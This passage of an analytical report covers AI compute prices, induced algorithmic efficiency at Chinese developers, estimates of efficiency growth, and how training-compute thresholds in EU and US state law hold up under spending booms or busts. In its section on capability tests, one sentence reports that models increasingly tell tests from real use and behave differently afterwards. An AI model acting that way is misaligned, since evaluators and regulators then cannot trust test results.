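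Even measures of the same chip's rental price can differ widely. In mid-October, the average H100 transaction at neoclouds was $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). In late November, one tracker listed the B300 at $7.19 and another at $10.85. Anyone watching for a bust should therefore follow changes within one series rather than compare one tracker's price with a later price from another.

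### Who could use the cheap chips

Cash-rich incumbents are in the best position to take over a large site, because they have the engineers to do it, can keep its network intact and can wait years for a return. Whether they would want to buy would depend on the cause of the bust. If lenders had withdrawn while demand stayed strong, Microsoft could buy a failed neocloud's data centres and put them to use immediately. If demand had failed, Microsoft would have idle chips of its own and little reason to buy the data centres, unless they had scarce grid connections.

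Start-ups would gain less than the lower price implies. At a third of November's rent, a 10^26 FLOP run would cost $68 million, which a well-funded company could afford, but investors would be cautious when chips were cheapest. Start-ups that signed long contracts during the shortage would also keep paying the old price. Indian start-ups, for example, had turned to three-year commitments after rents rose 20–70% in a year, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*. New companies with cash and no old contracts would benefit most.

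Even after a deep bust, universities could not train frontier models, but they could do much more with smaller ones. The H100 time for a run of 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth the size of a frontier run, would fall from about $2 million to $700,000. At that price, a large grant could pay for several runs, enough to study how a safety method behaves as models grow. Universities would also need engineers to keep thousands of chips working together, and few departments have them.

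Governments could buy when private investors would not, and one that wanted its own frontier model could take over a whole site if export rules allowed it. Most other buyers, apart from incumbents, could train models somewhat behind the frontier. Cheap compute after a bust would therefore probably let more developers build such models before it made the best models much better.

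## Does scarce compute push developers to more efficient algorithms?

Developers whose chip budgets shrink can try to get more out of the chips they have. Economists call this induced innovation. When an input becomes scarce or expensive, inventors put more effort into using less of it. John Hicks described the idea in *The Theory of Wages* (1932), mainly with labour in mind. If the effect is strong for compute, a spending slowdown would delay AI capabilities less than one would predict from compute alone, and chip restrictions would lose effectiveness sooner.

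But a shortage also leaves researchers with less compute to test new ideas, which slows algorithmic progress in the compute-slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues. A small calculation shows how the two effects compete. Suppose algorithmic efficiency grows in proportion to

*s* × *E*^λ

where *s* is the share of research effort that goes into saving compute, and *E* and λ are, as in that model, the compute for experiments and how much it helps. If *E* halves and λ is 0.5, the second term falls to 71% of its old value. A developer with half its researchers working on efficiency could make up the loss by raising that share to 71%. If λ is 1, it would have to move everyone. The share can't go above 100%, while the shortfall in compute can keep growing, so induced innovation would probably offset the first year or two of a slowdown better than the later ones.

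### How much compute does a new algorithm take?

*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 innovations used to train two open models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the papers that introduced each innovation. Half of the innovations would still have been possible with only the compute used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, or with only eight H100 chips. The published experiments for the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, used about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on a single machine. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no training because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics.

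These figures cover only published experiments, so they leave out failed ideas and later tests on larger models. The total compute required per innovation has also grown about 2.5-fold a year, excluding innovations that needed almost none. On that trend, the median would reach 10^24 FLOP in 2028, which is about $2 million of H100 time at November's rents and more than most universities could pay.

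A method can also take little compute to invent and still need a lot of compute to be very useful. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared transformers with LSTMs, the older networks they replaced, by training both at a range of small sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times as much to reach a better level. Extrapolating both trends to the training budgets of 2017 gives a gap of about 77 times.

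Most of the other innovations Gundlach and colleagues tested helped about equally at every size, and together improved efficiency by less than 10 times. Extrapolating to a 2023 compute budget of 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, they estimated an overall efficiency gain of 3,360 times since 2012. The move to transformers and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. With a budget of only 10^16 FLOP, the total gain might be 20 times.

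If this is right, a developer short of compute could invent a method as important as the transformer without recognizing its value, because the method would look ordinary in small tests. But the evidence is indirect. The largest model in the experiments had 29 million parameters, or weights, so most of the 3,360-fold gain is extrapolated. The estimate also depends on how well the researchers tuned the LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) searched a large set of historical models for gains that grow with scale and found them negligible.

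Another explanation for the pattern, from Cunningham and colleagues, is that researchers developed methods suited to large scale because they expected to have ever more compute. This would also be induced innovation, but driven by abundant compute instead of scarce compute. If compute stopped growing, researchers might turn to methods that improve results at a fixed scale, and progress would slow less than the historical record implies. This can't be tested with past data, because compute grew throughout the period.

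### What DeepSeek changed

Chinese developers are the main test case. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules in 2023 and 2024. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek built its V3 and R1 models on the H800, a chip Nvidia designed for China to comply with the 2022 rules. The H800 calculates about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly.

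V3, released in December 2024, saves compute in three main ways. First, its 671 billion parameters are divided mostly among small sub-networks called experts, and a router picks only a few experts for each token, so the model uses just 37 billion parameters at a time. Second, V3 compresses the record of earlier text that a model keeps in memory while it writes. DeepSeek introduced this compression in V2, and said V2 needed 93% less memory for this record than the company's earlier 67-billion-parameter model. Third, V3 does most of its large multiplications in training with 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit ones, which halves the data to store and move and roughly doubles the chip's peak speed.

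DeepSeek also reorganised how its chips shared the work. According to *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026), these changes made up for the H800's limited bandwidth. They are the clearest sign of induced innovation in the case, since a company with unrestricted H100s would have had much less reason to make them.

R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check. This kind of training often involves training a second large model to evaluate the first one's attempts. DeepSeek instead scored each answer relative to other answers to the same question, which saved the compute a second model would have needed.

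DeepSeek's V3 report put the cost of training at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million H800-hours at an assumed rent of $2 each. That covered the main training run, an extension to longer texts and the final tuning. It excluded salaries and, as the report stated, earlier research and all the experiments on designs and data. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3. If DeepSeek's experiments took nine times as much compute as its final run, the ratio estimated for OpenAI in 2024, the compute bill for V3 would have been about $56 million. That is still cheap for a model close to the frontier, but many people compared the $5.6 million with American companies' entire budgets, which made the gain in efficiency look far larger than it was.

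### What DeepSeek V4 and Kimi K3 add

By 2026, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, were putting much of the compute they saved into larger models. A common rule of thumb is that training takes about 6 FLOP per active parameter per training token. The two companies' technical reports, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Kimi K2* (2025), give the parameter and token counts for this calculation, and DeepSeek's V3 report gives a figure of 14.8 trillion training tokens for that model.

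| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Approximate training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | 32 billion | 15.5 trillion | 3.0 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash (2026) | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (2026) | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP |

DeepSeek's V4-Flash used about a quarter less training compute than V3, but it beat V3.2, an improved version of V3, on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests before final tuning. V4-Pro used about three times as much compute as V3, and DeepSeek estimates that this model trails the best models in reasoning by three to six months.

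V4's most striking savings are in inference. When processing a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the computation per token that V3.2 needed and 10% of the memory for storing earlier text, which lets DeepSeek run more agents on the same chips.

Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, is larger again. According to its technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), it has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion of them for each token, more than three times as many as K2 uses. It activates 16 of 896 experts at a time. It also has a more efficient form of attention and, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains, lets each layer draw selectively on earlier layers.

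Moonshot AI's launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), claims that these changes and better training data made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2 at turning compute into capability. It also concedes that K3 is still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. K3 costs $15 per million output tokens and, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute for American models, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

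### Did scarcity cause the gains?

Moonshot's president, Yutong Zhang, said the company could not simply add compute and that this "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency", according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies in which those affected by export controls spent more on research and filed more patents. Higher research spending shows that a company is trying harder, but it is weak evidence of whether the company ends up ahead of where it would have been without the controls.

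The pace of Moonshot's gains is a reason to doubt that scarcity greatly sped up its research. K2 and K3 came out a year apart, so the claimed improvement works out at 2.5 times a year, slightly below the threefold yearly gain that *Algorithmic progress in language models* found for the whole field up to 2023. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but one would expect a large speedup to produce a bigger number, particularly in the company's own marketing. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* adds that K3's preliminary score on the Epoch Capabilities Index falls exactly on the existing trend for Chinese models.

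Many of the methods also came from people who were not short of chips. Google researchers applied sparse expert layers to language models in 2017. Barnett catalogued 17 innovations in DeepSeek-V3, of which DeepSeek had developed five. He thinks that share may be too high because developers tend to cite their own work. Chinese companies also borrow from one another. *Kimi K2* describes a compressed attention memory similar to V3's, and both K2 and V4 use Muon, a training method that independent researchers published in 2024.

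Distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one, may also have helped Moonshot. *On Kimi K3, Its Capabilities and Related Discontents* argues that distillation from Anthropic's Claude is part of the explanation for K3, though nowhere near all of it. To that extent, Moonshot's model benefited from compute that Anthropic paid for.

Companies with large supplies of compute also have strong reasons to save it, since demand from customers in 2026 has exceeded what their chips can serve. So even the best-funded American developers face the kind of scarcity that could induce innovation, and comparing them with Chinese developers means comparing two degrees of scarcity.

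In July, SemiAnalysis called Chinese developers "simply too compute poor to truly reach the frontier". Days later, the Chinese developer Moonshot released K3, which came closer to the frontier than SemiAnalysis had suggested but did not overtake the leaders. According to The Decoder's *Just like DeepSeek, China's Kimi K3 is forcing Western AI labs*, Anika Somaia of Google DeepMind argued that Western policy and investment rest on an unproven assumption that computing power determines capability.

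Export controls seem to have changed which efficiency gains Chinese developers pursued, most clearly in communication between chips. There is little evidence that the controls made algorithms improve faster overall. Progress would probably be slower in a worldwide spending slowdown than it was in China under the controls, because DeepSeek and Moonshot could take methods, and perhaps training data, from companies with far more compute. If every developer were short of compute at once, there would be fewer large experiments to learn from.

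### How fast does algorithmic efficiency grow?

Estimates differ widely, partly because they measure different things. The last column shows how long each rate would take to cut the compute needed for a fixed capability by 90%.

| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | Time to fall tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Initial training, 2012–2023 | about 3 times | 25 months |
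| Ho and colleagues | The most capable models | about 6 times (range 1–50) | 15 months |
| MIRI, median | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 16 times | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | Catching up, 2023–2025 | 60 times | 7 months |

The threefold figure is the standard historical estimate. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three estimates between 3 and 4 times a year, one of which is a guess by Dario Amodei.

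Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, first put 179 models on one scale of capability by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then compared models within Llama families, as the compute-slowdown paper did, and found that capability rose by 0.168 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models of each period, capability also rose by 0.297 points a year beyond what extra compute explained. To match a year of that with compute alone, a developer would need

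*e*^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

times as much.

The result depends heavily on the first number. The Llama 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and Ho and colleagues have no good explanation for the difference. When they followed the models with the most efficient algorithms in each period instead of the most capable models, the central estimate rose to a factor of 9 a year, with a range of 3 to 40.

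The highest estimates come from a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. His *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds, for each capability level, the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fits a line through them. The median slope is a 16-fold fall in the compute needed per year, and an average weighted by his own judgement is 60-fold. He expected a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% chance that it would be between 2-fold and 200-fold.

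These rates are partly due to the advantages of followers, who know the capability is possible, can copy published methods, and can train on the outputs of better models. Newer models also use more compute for reasoning when they answer, which training compute figures don't include, and some may do better on benchmarks than in real use. The catch-up rate is therefore more useful for predicting when other developers will match today's best model, and the frontier rate is more useful for predicting when the best model itself will improve.

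These numbers are all rough. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that relaxing some assumptions could change certain estimates by nearly a factor of ten. It also suggests that most of the progress may come from better training data instead of new algorithms. That would matter in a slowdown, because cleaning and writing data takes people as well as chips.

### Who gains when efficiency improves?

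Efficiency helps small and large developers in different ways. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects. The access effect is that reaching a given level of performance costs less, so more people can do it. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, thanks to both better algorithms and cheaper chips. The performance effect is that anyone who keeps spending the same amount gets a better model.

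Take three developers that can afford training runs of 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and suppose that a certain capability takes 10^26 FLOP with today's algorithms. If efficiency triples each year and all three have the same methods, their effective compute grows as follows, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Developer (illustrative) | Today | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
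| Small | 1 | 3 | 9 | 27 |
| Medium | 10 | 30 | 90 | 270 |
| Large | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 |

The capability requires 100 units, so only the large developer has it today. The medium developer reaches it after about 25 months and the small one after about 50, which is the access effect. By the time the medium developer gets there, the large one has 1,000 units and may have found capabilities nobody had seen before. This performance effect keeps the large developer ten times ahead of the medium one, however fast efficiency grows.

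Leaders have usually raised their spending faster than everyone else, which widens the gap. If the large developer also doubled its physical compute each year, it would have 3,600 units after two years, 40 times as many as the medium developer. A spending slowdown would stop the gap from widening but would not by itself close it.

The table may underestimate how long the small developer would need to reach the capability. Gundlach and colleagues believe the most valuable improvements work best at large scale. If so, the small developer's efficiency might only double each year, and it would need more than six and a half years instead of about four. Leading developers also keep some of their best methods secret, which could delay it further.

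Publishing a model's weights has the opposite effect, because other people can then run the model without training anything, as they can with K3. They still need a fair amount of hardware, and Moonshot recommends at least 64 linked chips to run K3 well.

### What this means for controls on compute

Suppose a government limits a rival to training runs of 10^25 FLOP, and a dangerous capability currently requires 10^26. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year, the limit delays the rival by about 25 months. At the catch-up rates in MIRI's estimate, the delay is seven to ten months. A fixed compute limit therefore becomes less effective over time at blocking any particular capability, as does a legal threshold stated in FLOP.

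The limit can still affect who reaches new capabilities first. If the rival has a tenth of the leader's compute and no better algorithms, the leader will probably meet each new danger first. Pilz and colleagues therefore want governments to focus on the largest developers, requiring them to test for dangerous capabilities and share what they find. Defenders could then use the months before others catch up, for instance by having the leading model find and fix software flaws that weaker models could later exploit. This works less well where attack is much easier than defence, as it may be in biology.

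A spending slowdown would change these intervals unevenly. Leading developers would take longer to reach new capabilities, but smaller developers could keep catching up to existing ones using public methods. So defenders would gain the least time against dangers that a leading model already poses.

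## Where should training-compute thresholds be set when spending and efficiency diverge?

A training-compute threshold is the amount of training compute, measured in FLOP, above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given capability, while higher spending increases the compute used in the largest training runs. A threshold that separated risky models from harmless ones when lawmakers chose it can therefore separate them poorly two years later. How it fails depends on whether efficiency or spending is growing faster, and a spending slowdown would change which one is.

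### Why laws count training compute

Lawmakers wanted a test that a developer could apply before training a model. Nobody can measure an untrained model's capabilities, but a developer has to reserve chips in advance, so it knows roughly how much compute it will use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives several other reasons to base the test on compute. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, and more capable models can do more harm. Compute also tracks cost, so a high threshold spares small companies. A cloud provider can also confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the customer's methods.

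*Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, published by the European Commission's research centre, describes two ways developers can estimate a model's total training compute. The first is to multiply the number of chips by their speed and running time. One Nvidia A100 running at its full rated speed for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations, so reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week would take about 53,000 of them, and more in practice because chips rarely reach that speed. The second is to calculate the total from the number of parameters and the amount of training data, which is harder for models with complex designs.

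### The thresholds in EU and state law

The EU AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning those whose capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP qualifies. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

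The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to estimate compute before the main training run starts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the 10^25 FLOP threshold. It can argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it has to supply the evidence, and the duties apply while the Commission decides. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, and its guidance on AI agents lists autonomy and tool use as factors that can determine whether it does.

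California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 set the threshold ten times as high, covering models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Their heavier duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The Illinois General Assembly's text of SB 315 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning (further training for a particular purpose) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and error). From January 2028, it also requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing serious risks, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The three states' laws apply to any developer whose models people in those states can use, largely regardless of where the company has its offices.

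Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) lists an extra condition for New York, that the compute must have cost over $100 million, while Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls the three states' definitions "materially identical". Skadden may be describing New York's law as it stood before the state rewrote it, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) says happened in 2026.

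The EU also amended its AI Act in July 2026 but kept the original timetable for the rules on general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force*. The consolidated text of 27 July, on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still sets the threshold at 10^25 floating-point operations. The same article requires the Commission to change the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make it outdated, which it can do through a delegated act, without a new law.

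### What two years of growth do to a fixed threshold

Suppose the largest run today takes 10^26 FLOP. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, in two years a developer will need only 10^26 / 3² ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP to match that run's capability. At sixfold growth, which is within the range of published estimates, it will need 10^26 / 6² ≈ 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP. Over the same two years, the largest run grows 25-fold if training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, but only 2.25-fold if growth slows to 1.5-fold a year.

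| Training compute per year | Efficiency per year | FLOP for today's 10^26 capability | Largest run | A fixed 10^26 threshold catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.5 × 10^27 | too many |
| 5 times | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.5 × 10^27 | the wrong ones |
| 1.5 times | 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 2.25 × 10^26 | somewhat too few |
| 1.5 times | 6 times | 2.8 × 10^24 | 2.25 × 10^26 | far too few |

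When spending grows fast and efficiency slowly, the threshold covers models trained with as little as a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute. That includes too many models for a regulator that wants to watch only the most advanced ones. A regulator worried about a particular danger might still want to cover them all, since each is at least as capable as the 10^26 model that worried lawmakers two years earlier. EU law leans toward the first aim, because it defines risk relative to the most advanced models. The state laws are closer to the second, because they address catastrophic harm, and a model's ability to cause such harm doesn't depend on whether a competitor has trained a larger one.

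When spending and efficiency both grow fast, the 10^26 FLOP state threshold still covers many models far behind the leader, but it excludes any model trained with between 2.8 × 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP that can do everything today's largest can. DeepSeek's V4-Pro illustrates how a capable model could fall below the threshold. DeepSeek estimates that it is only three to six months behind the best models in reasoning, yet its initial training used about a tenth of the compute set by the state threshold and just less than the EU's. About 3% more compute in later training would take it over the EU threshold, so in such cases coverage can depend on exactly how compute is counted.

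When spending grows slowly, the main problem with a 10^26 FLOP threshold is that it misses models it was meant to cover. Few developers train above it, while efficiency gains let many others reach the capability that once required that much compute. If efficiency also grows slowly, the threshold stays useful for longer, but after two years it still misses models that reach this capability with as little as one-ninth of the compute.

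A slowdown also makes the law easier to avoid. In the slow-spending cases, the leader could stay under the threshold by cutting its largest run from 2.25 × 10^26 to 10^26 FLOP. Efficiency gains would make up the loss in about nine months if efficiency grew threefold a year, or about five months if it grew sixfold. If training compute had grown fivefold a year, the leader would have to cut its largest run by 96%, and threefold annual efficiency growth would take 35 months to make up the loss.

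The scenario in the table's last row probably can't last long among leading developers, because they need compute to find better algorithms. It is more plausible for followers. At the 16-fold yearly catch-up rate in MIRI's median estimate, a follower would need about 4 × 10^23 FLOP after two years, far below every threshold that triggers the heavier duties.

### How many models will pass 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP?

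In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many released models will exceed each threshold. They assumed that total compute for AI grows about 4.1-fold a year and that developers use 40% of it to train released models, falling to 30% from 2027. They divided this training compute among models of different sizes as developers did between 2017 and 2023, and ran the calculation 1,000 times with different assumptions about growth and the largest model's share.

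| End of year | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

The figures are cumulative medians, with 90% intervals in brackets. The method's intervals for 2020–2023 contained every actual count, although the pattern it relies on came partly from the same years. A given law would not cover every model, because some developers release models only in other countries. The database leaves out obscure models, which makes the medians too low.

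In April 2025, about 30 public models were above 10^25 FLOP and two were above 10^26. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only "a handful" exceeded 10^26 by July 2026, and cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A handful in July looks low against a forecast of 12 to 38 by December. Developers may have moved compute from training to inference and experiments faster than the forecast assumed, or the count may omit runs whose size developers keep secret. The forecast looks more accurate for the lower threshold. It implies about 32 new models above 10^25 during 2026, and Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models would soon pass that level.

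Kumar and Manning also counted models relative to the largest run to date. Their medians are 6–8 new models a year within a factor of about 3 of that run, 14–16 within a factor of 10, and 20–24 within a factor of about 32. That is close to 15 models for each factor of ten, which gives a rough formula:

new models caught per year ≈ 15 × log₁₀(largest run / threshold)

In the two-year example, a fixed 10^26 threshold would cover about 21 new models a year if spending kept growing fast and about five if it slowed. The formula assumes that developers keep dividing their compute between large and small models as they did before. A bust that eliminated half the developers would probably lower both numbers.

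### What training FLOP leave out

A developer can greatly improve a model after its main training run with little extra compute. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that such improvements can have the same effect as using 5 to 20 times as much training compute, although fine-tuning usually adds only about 1% to the total. DeepSeek's reported cost of turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 was about 5% of V3's training cost. The EU and Illinois count this additional compute, but it barely changes a model's total even when the model can do much more. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come after the main training run.

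Counting later training also raises the question of who is responsible for a modified model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that another company becomes the provider of a modified model only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute. A change that used as little compute as the step from V3 to R1 would fall far short of that. In Illinois, by contrast, CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reported that opponents of SB 315 argued that small companies building on someone else's large model could count as frontier developers themselves. The revenue test would at least exempt them from the heavier duties.

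Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's outputs, also weakens the link between compute and capability. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that it could keep a capable model below the threshold. A regulator could count the stronger model's training compute toward the distilled model's total, but a developer that distilled a competitor's model through its public service may not know how much compute the competitor used.

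Heavy inference leaves the training total completely unchanged. Suppose a model solves a hard problem in 5% of independent attempts, and its user can recognise a correct answer. With *n* attempts, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.95^*n*

A user who can afford 17 attempts has a 58% chance of succeeding at least once. If a bust cuts the price of renting chips to a third, the same user can afford 51 attempts, and the chance rises to 93%. A bust could make models below the threshold more dangerous even if no one trains a new one.

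### Is a crude first filter good enough?

The machine-learning researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing". She called hard-coded thresholds shortsighted and likely to fail. The European regulation think tank CERRE (2025) objects on legal grounds that a one-dimensional compute test departs from the AI Act's original principle of regulating AI systems by their use, whatever their technology.

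Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a poor measure of risk, but they argue that a threshold only has to identify which models deserve a closer look. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold should notify the regulator and test it, and the results should determine which safeguards the model needs. Other measures predict risk better, but regulators can't use them as early or as cheaply. Heim and Koessler think Hooker's paper overlooks this limited role for thresholds.

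Heim and Koessler's argument is persuasive when crossing the threshold brings only light duties. A wrongly included developer would have to file a notification and run some tests, which would cost little compared with a training run of this size. The argument is less persuasive for the EU's rule, where crossing 10^25 FLOP brings the full set of systemic-risk duties unless the developer persuades the Commission that they shouldn't apply. It also doesn't address dangerous models that the filter misses. Those models never get a closer look, so they are a bigger problem for this approach than unnecessary notifications are.

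The burden of unnecessary notifications also depends on how many people are available to read them. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the EU's evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began in August 2026. Arab48 reported in *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) that by October the Commission was reviewing answers from more than 30 companies about their safety measures. If all 77 models in Kumar and Manning's forecast for the end of 2026 fell under EU law, the unit would have about one person for every two models.

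### Moving the threshold

The simplest remedy is for a regulator to revise the threshold on a schedule, but Heim and Koessler show that there is dispute even over whether to raise or lower it. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, while a regulator might raise it if there is evidence that models just above it are harmless or if a growing number of small developers would have to comply.

The EU has been slow to revise its threshold even without a downturn. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to relieve local companies, and that Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also supported a revision. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) describes an internal note that listed a compute-threshold review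 among the Commission's priorities for 2026. By April, the Commission had still not committed to a change. In an overshoot, such a delay would leave officials with a growing backlog of notifications. In a bust, a higher threshold designed during the boom might take effect just as developers stopped training larger models.

Alternatively, a law could lower the threshold automatically as efficiency improves, by dividing it by the estimated yearly gain. It could also define the threshold relative to the largest run. Kumar and Manning describe a version in which a regulator looks up the largest existing model and, for the next three months, covers any new model with at least a tenth of its compute. The formula above gives these rough counts after two years, starting from a 10^26 threshold:

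| Growth per year (compute, efficiency) | Fixed threshold | Indexed to efficiency | A tenth of the largest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 times, 3 times | 21 | 35 | 15 |
| 5 times, 6 times | 21 | 44 | 15 |
| 1.5 times, 3 times | 5 | 20 | 15 |
| 1.5 times, 6 times | 5 | 29 | 15 |

Indexing the threshold to efficiency gains keeps it at the same capability, but in an overshoot it would cover two to three times as many models as a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run, most of them far behind the leader. In a bust, the index might overstate efficiency gains. If lawmakers based it on sixfold gains and a shortage of experiments cut the real figure to threefold, the threshold would fall to 2.8 × 10^24 FLOP when it should be 1.1 × 10^25. Officials would be examining models with as little as a quarter of the compute that the original capability requires. Published estimates of efficiency growth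 range from 3 to 60 times a year, so developers would also have good grounds to challenge any official rate.

A relative threshold keeps regulators' workload steady but ignores how dangerous the models are. In the fast-spending case, it would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP. With threefold efficiency growth, a model just below it would have more than 22 times the effective compute of today's largest, yet its developer would have no duties. If the threshold is tied to the largest run ever, the law could stop covering new models after a bust. Suppose a developer trained a model with 2.5 × 10^27 FLOP just before the bust and nobody could afford more than 2 × 10^26 afterwards. The law would cover no new model, however much algorithms improved. Using the largest run of the past year would avoid this, provided that developers reported their runs honestly.

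### Testing models, counting money or regulating companies

Capability tests are a closer measure of what lawmakers care about than training compute is, and they can catch a small model that distillation or later training has made dangerous. But they come too late to be the first filter, because someone must train a model before anyone can test it. Bengio and colleagues also report that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a model can behave well in a test and differently afterwards. In an overshoot, evaluators would fall further behind. In a bust, developers might cut their testing budgets, and cheap inference could let users run a model with more compute than evaluators did, giving it abilities it lacked in testing.

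A spending test is easy to audit but depends on chip prices. Another Illinois bill would cover a model trained with more than 10^26 operations or with compute costing over $100 million. A 10^26 FLOP run costs about twice the cost limit at November's H100 rents, but it would fall below that limit if a bust cut rents to a third. The bill's FLOP test would still cover the run, but a law that required both conditions, as New York's does according to Skadden, would not. If an overshoot doubled rents from their November level, $100 million would buy only about 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, so the cost test would cover much smaller training runs.

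Revenue tests have a different weakness. A start-up could buy a bankrupt neocloud's cluster and train a 10^26-FLOP model before it had any customers, and it would escape the states' heavier duties until the year after its revenue passed $500 million. An established developer could also escape those duties if its revenue fell below that level, even while its models stayed in use. In an overshoot, the test would cover more developers as AI revenue rose. If opponents of the Illinois bill read its definition correctly, some of these might be retailers or banks that had only adapted an open model but had large revenues from other businesses.

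A law could instead regulate companies, for example any company whose total research and training compute in a year passes a set amount. Its duties would then cover everything the company builds, including small distilled models and systems used only internally, and the company could not escape them by splitting one large run into several smaller ones. The workload would grow more slowly in an overshoot, because a developer that releases ten models still needs only one set of security rules and one team of inspectors. The three states already do part of this by placing their heavier duties on large developers, but a developer must still train a 10^26-operation model before the law applies to it.

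Rules that apply only to companies above a certain size work worst when those companies fail. A bankrupt developer's administrator could sell its model weights to a buyer too small for the law to cover, and the buyer could then run a dangerous model without having trained it. Lawmakers could close this gap by attaching the security and reporting duties to the weights as well, so that any buyer would inherit them. In an overshoot, the main gap would be newcomers that grow from nothing to a frontier-sized run within a year, which a law based only on the previous year's compute would miss.

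### Choosing a number without knowing which way spending will go

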